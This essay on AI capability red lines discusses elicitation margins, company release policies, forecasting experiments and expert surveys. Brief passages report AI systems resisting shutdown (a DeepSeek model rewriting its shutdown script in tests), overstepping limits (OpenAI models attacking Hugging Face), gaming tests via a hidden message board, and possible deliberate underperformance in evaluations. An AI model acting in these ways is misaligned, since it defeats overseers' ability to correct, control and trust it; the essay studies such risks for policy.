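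A company loses more by deleting a finished model than by canceling a training run, because it has already paid for the model and its customers may rely on it. It also cannot reverse the deletion if the new method turns out to matter less than it first seemed. Deleting the model does nothing about copies already outside the company's control.

Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic would delete a finished model only as a last resort. It would first try temporary measures, such as blocking some answers, using a weaker model for the dangerous subject, or moving the weights to an isolated network.

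If a company could lose its best model because its staff found a better prompt, they would have little reason to look for one. Requiring stronger safeguards first when a finished model crosses a red line, and deletion only if those fail, also does less to discourage the research that makes tests accurate. The critic, too, thought most existing red lines were meant to trigger safeguards rather than a halt, and that developers could keep improving their countermeasures as elicitation improved.

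### Adding later gains to the lead-time rule

The lead-time rule places the red line low enough for safeguards to be ready before new models become dangerous. It needs one more term to allow for gains that come after a model's own test. Let *g* be the factor by which better methods could later multiply the ability of a finished model. With *D* as the dangerous level, *L* as the lead time and *d* as the doubling time, the highest safe position for the line becomes:

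*R* = (*D* / *g*) × 2<sup>−*L*/*d*</sup>

With a lead time of 12 months, a doubling time of four months and *g* = 4:

*R* = (*D* / 4) × (1/8) = *D* / 32

If the danger begins with tasks that take an expert 40 hours, the company has to start preparing when its models can do 75-minute tasks. Without the margin *g*, it could have waited until they could do five-hour tasks. The margin has the same effect as lengthening the lead time by *d* × log<sub>2</sub>*g* months, or eight months here.

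The decision to publish a finished model's weights needs a different red line. This line doesn't need to allow for lead time, because the company can keep the weights until it has an answer. The company should publish only if the model's measured ability is below *D* / *g*, which is ten-hour tasks in this example. The same limit applies to a model that the company cannot protect from theft.

The difficulty is choosing *g*, which should cover only the hidden ability that testers cannot find yet. Today's testers can already find some of the hidden ability. On AISI's hacking tasks, leading models could complete tasks about seven times as long when given a larger token budget, whereas METR found no clear gain from switching to commercial agent software. A company should find gains like AISI's by testing properly. If it used a margin of seven instead, the line would drop to one fifty-sixth of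 the dangerous level.

Nobody has a reliable figure for that. Suppose, purely for illustration, that better methods double an old model's ability every year:

| How long the old model must stay safe | *g* | Limit for publishing the weights | When to start preparing safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 months | 1.4 | 28-hour tasks | 3.5-hour tasks |
| 2 years | 4 | 10-hour tasks | 75-minute tasks |
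| 4 years | 16 | 2.5-hour tasks | 19-minute tasks |

The critic's two-year theft may overstate the margin that a company needs, because a thief will stop using an old model once a better one is free. If open models are six months behind and double in ability every four months, they overtake the improving stolen model after *t* months, where:

(*t* − 6) / 4 = *t* / 12

A stolen copy stays valuable for nine months. Over that time, *g* is only about 1.7, and the company could start preparing when its model can do three-hour tasks. This is little comfort, because the thief may then have a dangerous model anyway. But it means strict security against theft achieves less while other developers keep publishing comparable weights. If those developers hold back their strongest models, a stolen copy stays valuable for longer and *g* should be larger.

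### When the margin catches harmless models

Each doubling of *g* moves the red line one doubling time earlier. In the example, another four months of leading models would need safeguards, even though possibly none of them is dangerous. Whether this is worthwhile depends mostly on what the safeguards cost.

Suppose a catastrophe would do $10 billion of damage and a set of filters costs $5 million a month. Four extra months of filtering cost $20 million, which is worth paying if it lowers the chance of the catastrophe by at least 0.2 percentage points. If crossing the line instead triggered a halt costing $1 billion a month, four extra months would have to lower the chance by at least 40 percentage points.

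A factor of two to four therefore seems defensible for filters and better security, especially since companies have to build these eventually, but it is much harder to defend for a halt to development. A company could reasonably set two lines, a low one that starts work on safeguards and a higher one that stops development if that work is unfinished. If the margin is so large that a line covers every model a company makes, including ones that plainly cannot do the dangerous thing, staff learn nothing when a model crosses it and will probably stop taking it seriously.

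One way to limit that problem is to base the margin on an easier task that testers can measure. Anthropic did this for AI research in 2025. To show that a model was below both research thresholds, it only had to show that the model could not do a wide range of two-to-eight-hour software tasks. A model that failed this checkpoint was probably far below either threshold. Once models could pass it, Anthropic had to begin testing for the full ability. The checkpoint gave the company a margin without having to forecast elicitation, although someone still had to judge how far such tasks were from a researcher's job.

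### Which attacker to plan for

The companies' rules are based on different assumptions about who will try to get more capability out of the model. Testers can match the effort of a realistic attacker, assume the most capable attacker they can imagine, or try to forecast what attackers will be able to do later.

Anthropic's 2025 policy required testers to assume that a realistic attacker might jailbreak or steal the model, and to consider what that attacker could gain from scaffolding, fine-tuning and expert prompting. At a minimum, testers had to train the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse as little as possible.

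The policy also required Anthropic to judge whether a model was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". Methods counted as widely accessible if a moderately resourced group could use them without confidential information or a large custom-built system. Anthropic wanted a safety margin for the months after a test, in case someone stole the model or used the company's own fine-tuning service to make it dangerous. It conceded in a footnote that estimating these effects was "very difficult given the state of research today".

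Anthropic used the passage of six months as one trigger for retesting because it had no direct measure of how much elicitation had improved. It aimed to finish each round of tests within about a month. If a model came out just below a threshold, the company could also allow less than the usual fourfold increase in effective compute before stopping to strengthen its safeguards.

Retesting works well for a model that Anthropic still controls, because the company can add filters or withdraw the model if the second test goes badly. Neither step would affect a stolen copy, so the company would only learn how dangerous the stolen model is.

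The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models requires companies that sign it to match the methods of likely misusers when testing, and to try to prevent models from hiding their abilities in tests. When deciding whether a risk is acceptable, they must also add a safety margin for possible gains in ability after the assessment, weak elicitation during it, and the chance that safeguards will fail. This margin covers everything that *g* is meant to cover and more. But the code doesn't specify its size, so two companies could use very different margins and both claim to comply.

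OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, ties testing effort to how a model will be released. Under the 2025 version, testers try to approximate what the attackers in OpenAI's threat scenarios could get from the model, using the best available scaffolding and a version that rarely refuses. They should also fine-tune the model if OpenAI plans to release its weights. The company treats the result of any single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model may later do.

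OpenAI's approach is the most sensible starting point, because the form of release determines both what an attacker can do and whether the company can correct a mistake. A chatbot user can reword requests and combine the answers with other tools. A customer of a fine-tuning service can also train the model, but the company can inspect the training data and close the account. Someone with the weights can do all of this in private, for as long as they like. Anthropic noted that its safeguard tests might be impossible for a model with published weights to pass.

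A realistic attacker is therefore a reasonable standard for a model on the company's servers, provided the company retests often. For open weights, realistic attackers include the most skilled person who will download the model over the next few years, so that standard is almost the same as assuming the worst case.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

OpenAI tried to measure the worst case before it published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Its researchers played a technically skilled attacker with a large computing budget and fine-tuned the bigger model to be as capable as possible in two dangerous areas. For biology, they used reinforcement learning on tasks related to creating biological threats and let the model browse the web. For hacking, they trained it to solve security exercises in an environment where it could write and run code.

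The fine-tuned model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had placed below its High threshold in both areas. The researchers also compared it with other developers' open models and found that gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological ability available in open models but did not substantially advance it. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

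This is much better evidence than a test of the model as released, because the researchers did what a capable attacker would do and had training expertise that few attackers could match at the time.

Being somewhat below o3 left a smaller safety margin than it appears to, though, because only weeks earlier OpenAI had described its previous models as on the cusp of the High threshold in biology. The model might have needed only a moderate improvement to reach that threshold, and OpenAI could not take the weights back if someone found one. The researchers measured what the best methods of 2025 could do, without adding a margin for better methods by 2027.

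Comparing the model with other open models gives a stronger argument for releasing it. If attackers can already download something almost as useful, one more model adds little danger. But every developer can make the same argument by pointing to the release before its own, so the danger could grow with each release unless there is also a fixed limit.

### DeepSeek's conditions for open weights

The Chinese company DeepSeek has built its release rules around such comparisons. On December 3, 2026, it published a 12-page summary of its systemic risk policy, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). DeepSeek still intends to publish weights, but a model it approves for its website and API now needs separate approval before anyone can download it.

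DeepSeek compares each new model with the strongest open model and with the leading closed ones. It does this separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, because a model with mediocre scores overall could still lead in one dangerous area. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) and ChinaTechNews describe three tiers:

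| Tier | Ability in a risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L1 | Below the strongest open model | Standard safety procedures |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open model, but below the leading closed ones | An analysis against DeepSeek's red lines, measures to reduce the risk, tests without guardrails, consideration of a phased release, and approval by an ethics committee |
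| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | No release unless the analysis documents a sufficient safety margin below the red lines, and the committee approves |

The filters on DeepSeek's servers do not come with the weights, which is a weakness of open release. DeepSeek will therefore run tests without the filters on every model it plans to publish. About a week before the policy came out, the safety organization Concordia AI showed that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40 percent of tests without the provider's filters, the condition relevant to someone who downloads the model. With the filters, the rate was 12 percent, ChinaTechNews reports.

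Removing filters is still a much weaker test than OpenAI's. It shows how the model behaves when someone downloads it and runs it unchanged, but attackers can also train it. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) explains that DeepSeek's policy also distinguishes a model that is able to deceive people from one that is also inclined to. This distinction is useful for a model on DeepSeek's own servers, but it offers less reassurance about open weights, because a user can change the model's inclinations by fine-tuning it.

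A model's tier also changes as other companies release models. Suppose DeepSeek finishes a model that matches the leading closed models at hacking. That puts it in L3, so DeepSeek needs a documented safety margin to publish it. Six months later, the closed models have improved and DeepSeek's model is in L2. If a rival then publishes stronger weights, DeepSeek's model drops to L1 and needs only the standard procedures. The model is no less dangerous than it was in L3, and better elicitation may have made it more dangerous.

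There is a reasonable case for waiting to release a model's weights until stronger weights are public. Holding back the weaker model would then protect few people, and the delay gives defenders time to fix the software flaws it could exploit. A delay helps less with biological weapons, because defenses against them take longer to build. The comparison could also be wrong, because the model that scores lower may gain more from later fine-tuning. A developer could reduce that risk by fine-tuning both models before comparing them.

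It is also odd that only L3 explicitly requires a safety margin. An L2 model can be the strongest available for download, and DeepSeek cannot recall it either. The reasoning behind *g* implies that any model with published weights needs a margin for later gains, whether or not a closed model is better.

If DeepSeek judges the remaining risk unacceptable, it can pause the release, choose another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). Removing the ability is the least dependable option for open weights, because fine-tuning often restored abilities in the experiments where they had been deliberately hidden. DeepSeek would therefore have to show that the ability stays removed after fine-tuning.

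刘 reports that the ethics committee that approves L2 and L3 releases has at least seven members from management, safety, legal, product and other teams, and can invite outside experts when necessary. DeepSeek also requires the people who evaluate a model to be independent of those who manage its release. These rules help guard against hurried decisions, but the company still judges its own models. ChinaTechNews notes that the policy relies on expert judgment instead of fixed numerical limits, and that DeepSeek does not promise to publish its full analysis of the safety margin for its most capable models. Each release will come with a statement of the risks DeepSeek assessed and its reasons for publishing. If that statement also gave the size of the margin and the fine-tuning methods used to estimate it, outsiders could check the estimate as elicitation improved and tell DeepSeek whether its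 next margin should be larger.

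## Whether evidence brings people who disagree to the same view

People may disagree about what a company's safety margin and test results mean, even when the company publishes both. Early supporters of red lines hoped that people with different views of AI risk would avoid this problem by agreeing in advance on a condition for stopping, then acting together if a model met it.

Karnofsky made this case in 2023, before he joined Anthropic. He thought there was at least a 10 percent chance of a world run by misaligned AI if developers built very advanced systems soon, on roughly the path they were then following. If everyone had shared his views, he would have wanted a global pause. But some people found such dangers far-fetched, some expected researchers to solve the problems in time, and others cared more about keeping the United States ahead. Karnofsky doubted that these groups would ever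 unite behind an immediate pause, but he thought they might all accept a conditional one.

He thought the most valuable step was to agree that companies and governments should prepare for a pause. They could revise the conditions for pausing later, and nobody had to accept that the first conditions were the only good reasons to pause.

Some people more worried than Karnofsky objected that this compromise left them out. He replied that he had aimed it at people who wanted less caution, because he thought winning them over was the most likely way to make progress. Another critic said Anthropic's first policy amounted to pausing when the company thought it was a good idea. An outside board with the power to approve the tests would have made the condition for pausing more than a statement of intent.

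The hope that evidence will bring people who disagree to the same view depends on them accepting a condition in advance and later agreeing that a model has met it. Companies and several governments adopted the general idea of red lines, but agreeing that a model had crossed one proved much harder.

### The zone of ambiguity

Anthropic had expected that each time a model crossed a threshold, the company would add its own safeguards and use the evidence to persuade other companies and governments to do the same. It could not handle the highest thresholds alone, so it was counting on the world to see the danger clearly by the time a model reached them.

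Instead, Anthropic's models entered the "zone of ambiguity". By February 2026, they passed most of the quick biology tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing them did not show that the risk was high, and slower evidence such as the laboratory trial did not settle the question.

The earlier example of 100 models and a biology quiz shows why such results persuade nobody. While most harmless models still fail the quiz, a pass raises the chance that a model is dangerous from 10 percent to 36 percent. Once most harmless models pass, a pass raises that chance only to 11 percent. A company whose model passes can then no longer cite a failed quiz as evidence of safety, but it has almost no evidence of danger either.

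Uncertainty about whether a model is dangerous can be a good enough reason for a cautious company to add safeguards to its own model, but it is a poor argument for persuading a rival that was not already worried. Anthropic concluded that its uncertainty made "a weak external case" for action across the industry.

Anthropic also blamed a political climate that favored competitiveness and growth, so clearer tests might not have been enough. And it had a reason to stress the ambiguity, because the ambiguity helped justify dropping its implied pause. But its account fits the 2025 releases, when three companies added safeguards even though none could say that its model was dangerous.

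### The adversarial collaboration

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an experiment that tested more directly what evidence might persuade people. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the experiment, an adversarial collaboration in which 22 participants with opposing views worked together to find out what would change each side's mind.

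Eleven participants were skeptics who had put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1 percent in an earlier tournament. Nine of them were superforecasters, generalists with a strong record of predicting events, and two were experts in relevant fields. The other eleven participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject well. The organizers expected this concerned group to put the risk of catastrophe above 10 percent. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, recommended some of the group's members.

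The two groups disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Such a catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, fewer than a million people were alive or the world economy was below $1 trillion a year.

Over eight weeks, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They argued on a private forum. Every two weeks, each person also had a video call with someone from the other group and tried to summarize that person's views. The skeptics also read essays by Karnofsky and questioned outside experts.

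The median forecast rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent among skeptics and fell from 25 to 20 percent among concerned participants. The debate caused little of even this small change. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them cited the growing public and political response to AI. By the end, each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main reason they still disagreed.

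The participants and organizers also suggested about 250 ideas for questions that might explain the disagreement, nearly all of which could be settled by 2030. The organizers turned the most promising into 33 questions for ten-minute forecasts, then chose four topics for forecasts that took about an hour. Participants estimated how likely each event was and how high the risk of catastrophe would be if it happened. From these estimates, the organizers calculated how much the answer to each question was expected to narrow the gap.

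The best question was close to a capability red line. It was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could devise effective strategies for copying themselves, acquire resources, and evade shutdown outside a controlled setting. The median concerned participant thought this was 25 percent likely, and the median skeptic thought it was 1 percent likely.

Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the effect with two participants, under the aliases Blake and Yael:

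| | Blake, skeptic | Yael, concerned | Gap, in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk of catastrophe, at the time | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If testers find the abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Combining the pair's forecasts gives a 22 percent chance that testers will find the abilities. The expected gap is then:

0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 = 21.6 points

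Rosenberg and colleagues, who measured disagreement on a logarithmic scale, report 21.48 points, about 5 percent less than the original gap.

For this pair, the gap narrows only if testers find nothing and Yael becomes less worried. If the alarming result arrives, the two end up further apart. That counts against the hope behind red lines, which was that people would come to agree when a model crossed one. But Blake was unusually unmoved by the alarming result. The median skeptic's estimate would rise tenfold, from 0.1 to 1 percent, which is a large change even though it closes less than one percentage point of the gap.

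The answers to other questions show how differently the two groups would react to the same event:

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance | Skeptics: chance | Concerned: risk if it happens | Skeptics: risk if it happens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Testers find the three abilities | 25% | 1% | 25% | 1% |
| AI creates and deploys new AI software by itself | 10% | 2% | 30% | 0.21% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 3% | 6% | 0.1% |
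| The median superforecaster puts AI extinction risk at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 28% | 1% |
| AI solves new mathematical problems | 10% | 20% | 20% | 0.12% |

These are medians, so a row may not describe any one person. For each group, the most informative question about the years to 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Of the nine skeptics who answered the question about whether alignment researchers would change their minds, seven would not have changed their own views at all in response.

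Most of the questions stay open until 2030, so nobody can yet say which group forecast better. The mathematics question looks effectively settled, because in September 2026 OpenAI's AI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow. Both groups had thought such progress unlikely, but had also said it would barely change their view of the risk.

OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. The attack does not settle the question about dangerous abilities, because breaking into another company's systems is different from surviving there while people try to shut the models down.

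The experiment was small, and tiny probabilities are hard to estimate. In one survey, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5 percent when people answered in percentages, and about 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples of unlikely events such as lightning strikes. Superforecasters may be less easily swayed by how a question is asked, but the difference between 0.1 and 1 percent probably deserves less weight than the gap between the groups.

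### Why shared evidence can leave a large gap

The expected effect could be small even if neither group was being stubborn. Under Bayes' rule, a person who sees new evidence should multiply their odds for a claim by how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A concerned person who starts at 20 percent has odds of 0.25 to 1, while a skeptic who starts at 0.12 percent has odds of about 0.0012 to 1.

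Suppose testers find a dangerous ability, and both people agree that this is ten times more likely if a catastrophe is coming than if one is not. Multiplying their odds by ten raises the concerned person's probability of catastrophe from 20 to 71 percent and the skeptic's from 0.12 to 1.2 percent. The gap between them grows from 20 points to 70, even though they interpret the evidence identically. To reach the concerned person's original 20 percent, the skeptic would need evidence about 200 times more likely if a catastrophe is coming.

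People may also have different ideas of how a catastrophe would come about, and then they will not agree on the multiplier:

| What the person thinks the finding means | Multiplier | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Concerned: the danger is close | 10 | 20% | 71% |
| Concerned: testers are catching problems in time | 0.8 | 20% | 17% |
| Skeptic: the danger is close | 10 | 0.12% | 1.2% |
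| Skeptic: the ability is real but weak | 1.5 | 0.12% | 0.18% |

Participants in the experiment gave similar reasons. One skeptic pointed out that a model might only barely have the three abilities, and that discovering them would probably lead people to build better safeguards. Some concerned participants also thought that good testing would be reassuring.

Consistency also limits how much people can expect to change their minds. A person's estimate today should equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely they think each one is. A skeptic who puts the risk at 0.1 percent should therefore expect at most a 10 percent chance of later putting it at 1 percent or higher.

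The groups were much closer on longer-term questions. Both thought it about 90 percent likely that AI would exceed people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. The skeptics put the chance of some very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years at 30 percent, and the concerned group at 40 percent. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median skeptic by 2450.

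People whose forecasts differ widely can disagree less about what to do. Several skeptics regarded even a 1 percent risk as high, and one thought that a 1 percent chance of most of humanity dying called for the same policies as a 25 percent chance. The institute's chief executive has since said that superforecasters and experts have been fairly close on AI's biological and cyber risks, the subject of most red lines. Agreement on those lines may therefore be easier than the 2023 experiment suggests.

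### What would change Cotra's and Narayanan's minds

In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (April 2025), Cotra and Narayanan discussed what observations would distinguish between their views. Narayanan, who is skeptical of early restrictions, thought AI would have to learn many jobs inside real organizations, so its effects would spread over decades. Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, feared that companies would use AI mainly to speed up their own research and then produce something far more capable than the public was prepared for.

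The conversation produced several observations that could change Narayanan's mind. He suggested some himself and agreed that Cotra's would matter too:

| Observation | Who suggested it | Position by December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attackers gaining on defenders in cybersecurity as AI improves | Narayanan | Unclear: attacks have become more capable, but so have defenses |
| A trial in which AI talks novices through making smallpox | Cotra | Not met |
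| AI companies letting AI lead teams, handle purchasing and move large sums | Cotra | Partly met at most |
| A general personal assistant that works well enough to want to use | Cotra | Arguably met, depending on how reliable it must be |
| Real-world skills learned mostly in a lab or simulation | Narayanan | Hard to judge from outside |

Narayanan wanted regular contests between automated attackers and defenders, like one that DARPA, the US defense research agency, ended in 2016. Without them, a spectacular break-in shows that attackers have improved but not that they are gaining on defenders. The finding that extra computing power helped AI more with attack tasks than with defensive ones is only weak evidence for Cotra's view.

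The smallpox trial shows how much a marker's conditions can matter. Narayanan said he could see a case for "some version of a pause" if the evidence was compelling and a pause would really limit attackers' access. A pause would do that only if open models were well behind the best closed ones. They are now only months behind, so he could accept an alarming result and still reasonably oppose a pause.

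The evidence on deference to AI inside AI companies has moved furthest toward Cotra's view. Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that within four years, models had gone from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. But people direct and check that code, whereas Cotra had described AI running a team or controlling a budget. Narayanan had said that kind of deference would be very strong evidence.

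Agents now browse the web and carry out long tasks, which in 2025 would have looked like strong evidence against a slow spread. Narayanan had said that a working assistant would make him want to understand how so many barriers had fallen so quickly. It is harder to establish whether agents learned mostly in simulation, because companies disclose little about their training data. OpenAI's decision in October to train its most advanced models without live internet access may help answer that question. If those models still handle messy real tasks well, the case for Narayanan's speed limit will look weaker.

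Cotra said less about what would reassure her, but she would have liked progress to require huge amounts of real-world data for each job, because harms would then appear first in smaller forms that people could learn from. The Hugging Face attack was arguably an early warning of this kind. But she had also worried that AI systems might coordinate against human control, and OpenAI's models had used a hidden message board to cheat on tests. The same episode gives some support to both Narayanan's belief in early warnings and Cotra's fear of coordination.

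Other evidence would fit both views. If AI changes the wider economy slowly for several years, that would match Narayanan's expectations and also those of Cotra, who thinks the largest effects may come late and suddenly.

They agreed most about measurement. Both wanted to know how AI companies use their own models, and Narayanan thought requiring companies to share this information was far easier to justify than restricting open weights. In 2026, METR got some access to this information at Anthropic, but METR's own researchers disagreed about whether the models had crossed Anthropic's research threshold. The access narrowed the dispute to a fairly specific question but did not settle it.

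### What moved company leaders in late 2026

On September 12, 2026, the heads of the four biggest AI companies reached a common position within nine hours, all endorsing a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Amodei published an essay calling for it, and OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and xAI's Elon Musk expressed support.

Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that two things had convinced him. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* summarizes them as the attack on Hugging Face and AI's growing ability to develop more advanced AI, which could outpace human understanding and control.

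Neither was a formal threshold. Anthropic did not declare that it had met its research threshold until November 10, two months later. Amodei probably knew the company's internal figures on research speed, and they may well have influenced him, but he did not wait for a model to reach a threshold.

Thresholds may have mattered more at OpenAI. Altman said that pacing AI development had been a major subject inside the company in recent weeks, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Those weeks included OpenAI's decision to classify Astra as Critical and the aftermath of the July attack. But OpenAI released Astra two days after that decision, so the classification alone did not lead it to slow down.

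The second round of calls, on November 30, is harder to attribute to any one event. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that Amodei described Anthropic's training delay as proactive. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* points to Democratic victories in the midterm elections and growing public concern, which had made safety legislation more likely. A company that expects new rules has good reason to help write them. Anthropic had also sold shares to the public two weeks before the calls.

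These motives help explain the timing, but they are less convincing as a full explanation. Anthropic had asked for regulation for years, and it delayed its own training as well as asking others to slow down. Fear of falling behind also makes a shared limit more attractive than a unilateral one, whatever a leader thinks of the risk.

The incidents and the speed of progress therefore seem to have influenced the leaders more than any measured threshold did. This fits the 2023 experiment, in which skeptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments but said real demonstrations of dangerous behavior would affect them. But it is weak evidence that incidents convert skeptics, because the leaders were not skeptics to begin with, and Amodei had worked on AI risks since 2016.

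People who started from other positions reacted differently. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* recounts that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's later plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies could afford and startups could not. These objections concern who would lose from a slowdown and who might gain, not whether the July attack happened or what the models could do, so no capability test can settle them. According to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprinted Axios column, the companies had signed a voluntary White House agreement by the end of September, but eleven weeks after the first call there were still no new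 laws.

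## How to write a red line that people with different views can accept

Wording a red line more precisely makes it easier to check, but makes it harder to get people with different views of AI risk to sign it.

### What experts want from a threshold

Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, asked 166 experts from government, business, academia and civil society how far they agreed with 98 statements. The experts answered in September and October 2024, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree):

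| Statement | Average |
| --- | --- |
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how people set thresholds | 1.54 |
| Thresholds should be enforceable | 1.46 |
| A company whose model crosses a red line should pause | 1.27 |
| Panels of different stakeholders should set thresholds | 1.08 |
| Thresholds should be numbers or numerical ranges | 0.62 |
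| Some thresholds should depend on training compute | 0.28 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The experts cared much more about outside checks than about numerical estimates of risk. These preferences are consistent, because an outside tester can see whether a model breaks into a test network without putting a number on the risk.

Their support for pausing depended on the question. The survey defined a red line as an ability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards, so agreeing to pause when a model crosses one is almost automatic. Support fell to 0.83 for a model that crosses a capability threshold when its developer lacks adequate safeguards. It fell to 0.50 for the general idea of using capability thresholds to decide whether to pause, which was one of the most divisive statements in the survey.

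On average, respondents from private companies opposed separate thresholds for open models (−0.42) and the use of training compute to decide which systems need closer scrutiny (−0.17), while the other respondents supported both (0.52 and 0.79). Companies that have to follow a rule that relies on either will probably resist it.

The survey may overstate support for thresholds in general. It never asked directly whether they were a good idea, and fewer than half of the invited experts took part.

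### Limit evaluations

A limit evaluation, the hardest practical test that is still safe to run, gives people something specific to agree on. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposed five criteria for choosing the abilities that deserve one:

1. There is a plausible way for a model with the ability to add to the risks society already faces.
2. Reducing that risk to a low level could require difficult safeguards. If the safeguards are cheap and quick, a company can simply add them.
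3. Without those safeguards, the damage could be very high. Karnofsky looked for a real chance of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion, or a substantial chance of one costing more than $10 billion.
4. The description is specific enough to guide the design of a limit evaluation.
5. The ability might emerge fairly soon.

The criteria exclude some familiar worries, such as fraud. AI could make fraud much easier, but early cases would probably lead banks to improve their detection before losses became catastrophic. The criteria also help opponents see why they disagree. Two people may agree that a model could help with hacking and differ only on whether the damage could reach $10 billion.

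Karnofsky's list of six candidate tripwires includes a model that could raise a moderately funded state's hacking program to the level of the best intelligence services. To test for this, a company would recruit people with the skills typical of such a program and give them the model. They would attempt attacks as difficult as those the best services have carried out, against organizations that had agreed to take part. They would leave sensitive data alone and tell each organization how they got in. Comparing their results with those of a second team without the model would show how much of their success was due to AI.

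Even if the team with the model succeeds, the model might lack the dangerous ability, because a controlled test differs from a real operation. But nobody has a harder practical test that could settle the question. Karnofsky therefore argues that people should "assume a strong possibility" that the model has the ability and put safeguards in place, even if they are costly.

This rule is a reasonable compromise between people with different views. It gives skeptics a demanding test that a quiz score cannot replace, and gives people who are worried a promise that nobody will ask for more proof once a model passes.

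Someone who expects models to hide their abilities has less reason to accept the bargain, because a deceptive model could fail the trial on purpose. Outside auditors could watch the trial and repeat parts of it, but they would also have to check how hard the company tried to bring out the model's ability. A limit evaluation comes late, so a company has to start building safeguards before a model passes it.

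### Earlier warning stages

In *Precursory Capabilities* (2025), Apollo Research, an organization that studies deceptive AI, proposes first reporting the smaller skills a model would need before it could do the dangerous thing. *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (2024), a longer paper on the idea, uses the example of robbing a vault. A thief might have to enter the building, find the vault and open it, and each skill brings the thief closer to the money.

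Apollo Research proposes grouping such skills into stages by how close they bring a model to a red line. A developer would report each skill to a government AI institute as soon as it was discovered, before releasing the model. The institute would guard the information more closely as models approached the line, and warn institutes in other countries that could keep it secure. Companies could also use the stages to trigger their own safeguards. Apollo Research suggests that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, could work out a first version, which standards organizations could eventually make official.

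For hacking, the stages might be finding a known flaw in a program, writing code that exploits it, moving between computers on a network, and completing a whole attack. Skeptics would give up little by accepting the early stages, because crossing one leads only to a report. Auditors could check these stages more easily than the final ability, since each needs only a short test.

But a skill is essential only if a model cannot do the task without it. A model that obtains a stolen password, for example, does not need to find a software flaw. If a model skips a stage, a strict sequence of warnings could falsely reassure people. Testers should therefore sometimes have the model try the whole task, even if it has failed an earlier stage.

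### Expected harm in dollars

A rule could also depend on how much harm a model would add. Anterola and colleagues have a formula that multiplies the number of attempts by the chance of success and the harm per success. They used it to convert the companies' different cyber thresholds into dollars of harm a year.

One of their examples covers ransomware attacks and takeovers of large companies' networks. They assume 50,000 attempts a year without AI, and suppose that public access to Claude Mythos Preview would add 10 percent, or 5,000 attempts. For the chance of success, they use the model's results on The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step simulated attack, which it completed in six of ten runs. They put the average damage at $4 million:

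5,000 × 0.60 × $4 million = $12 billion a year

Nine other kinds of attack, from phishing to national-scale sabotage, bring the total to $67.9 billion. The estimate doubles to $135.8 billion if the developer publishes the weights, and falls to about $320 million if only vetted customers can use the model. Safeguards would have to remove about 98.5 percent of the exposure from public access to bring the added harm below $1 billion a year.

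These figures illustrate the method and are not forecasts. Changing one assumption can change the answer a great deal. When Anterola and colleagues divide the network attack into stages and multiply the chances of completing each one, the chance of success falls from 60 percent to 8.4 percent, and the added harm falls from $12 billion to about $1.7 billion. But the $12 billion counts only new attempts. If the model also raised the success rate of the existing 50,000 attempts from 50 to 60 percent, it would add another 5,000 successful attacks and $20 billion in damage.

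The calculation also leaves out any help that AI gives defenders. That matters most for phishing and other mass attacks, which make up nearly three-quarters of the total. Even if defenders cancelled out all of that added harm, about $18 billion would remain, so the conclusion that public access adds more than $1 billion a year in harm is fairly robust within the model. The favorable result for vetted access is much weaker, because it depends on guesses about how well companies screen their customers.

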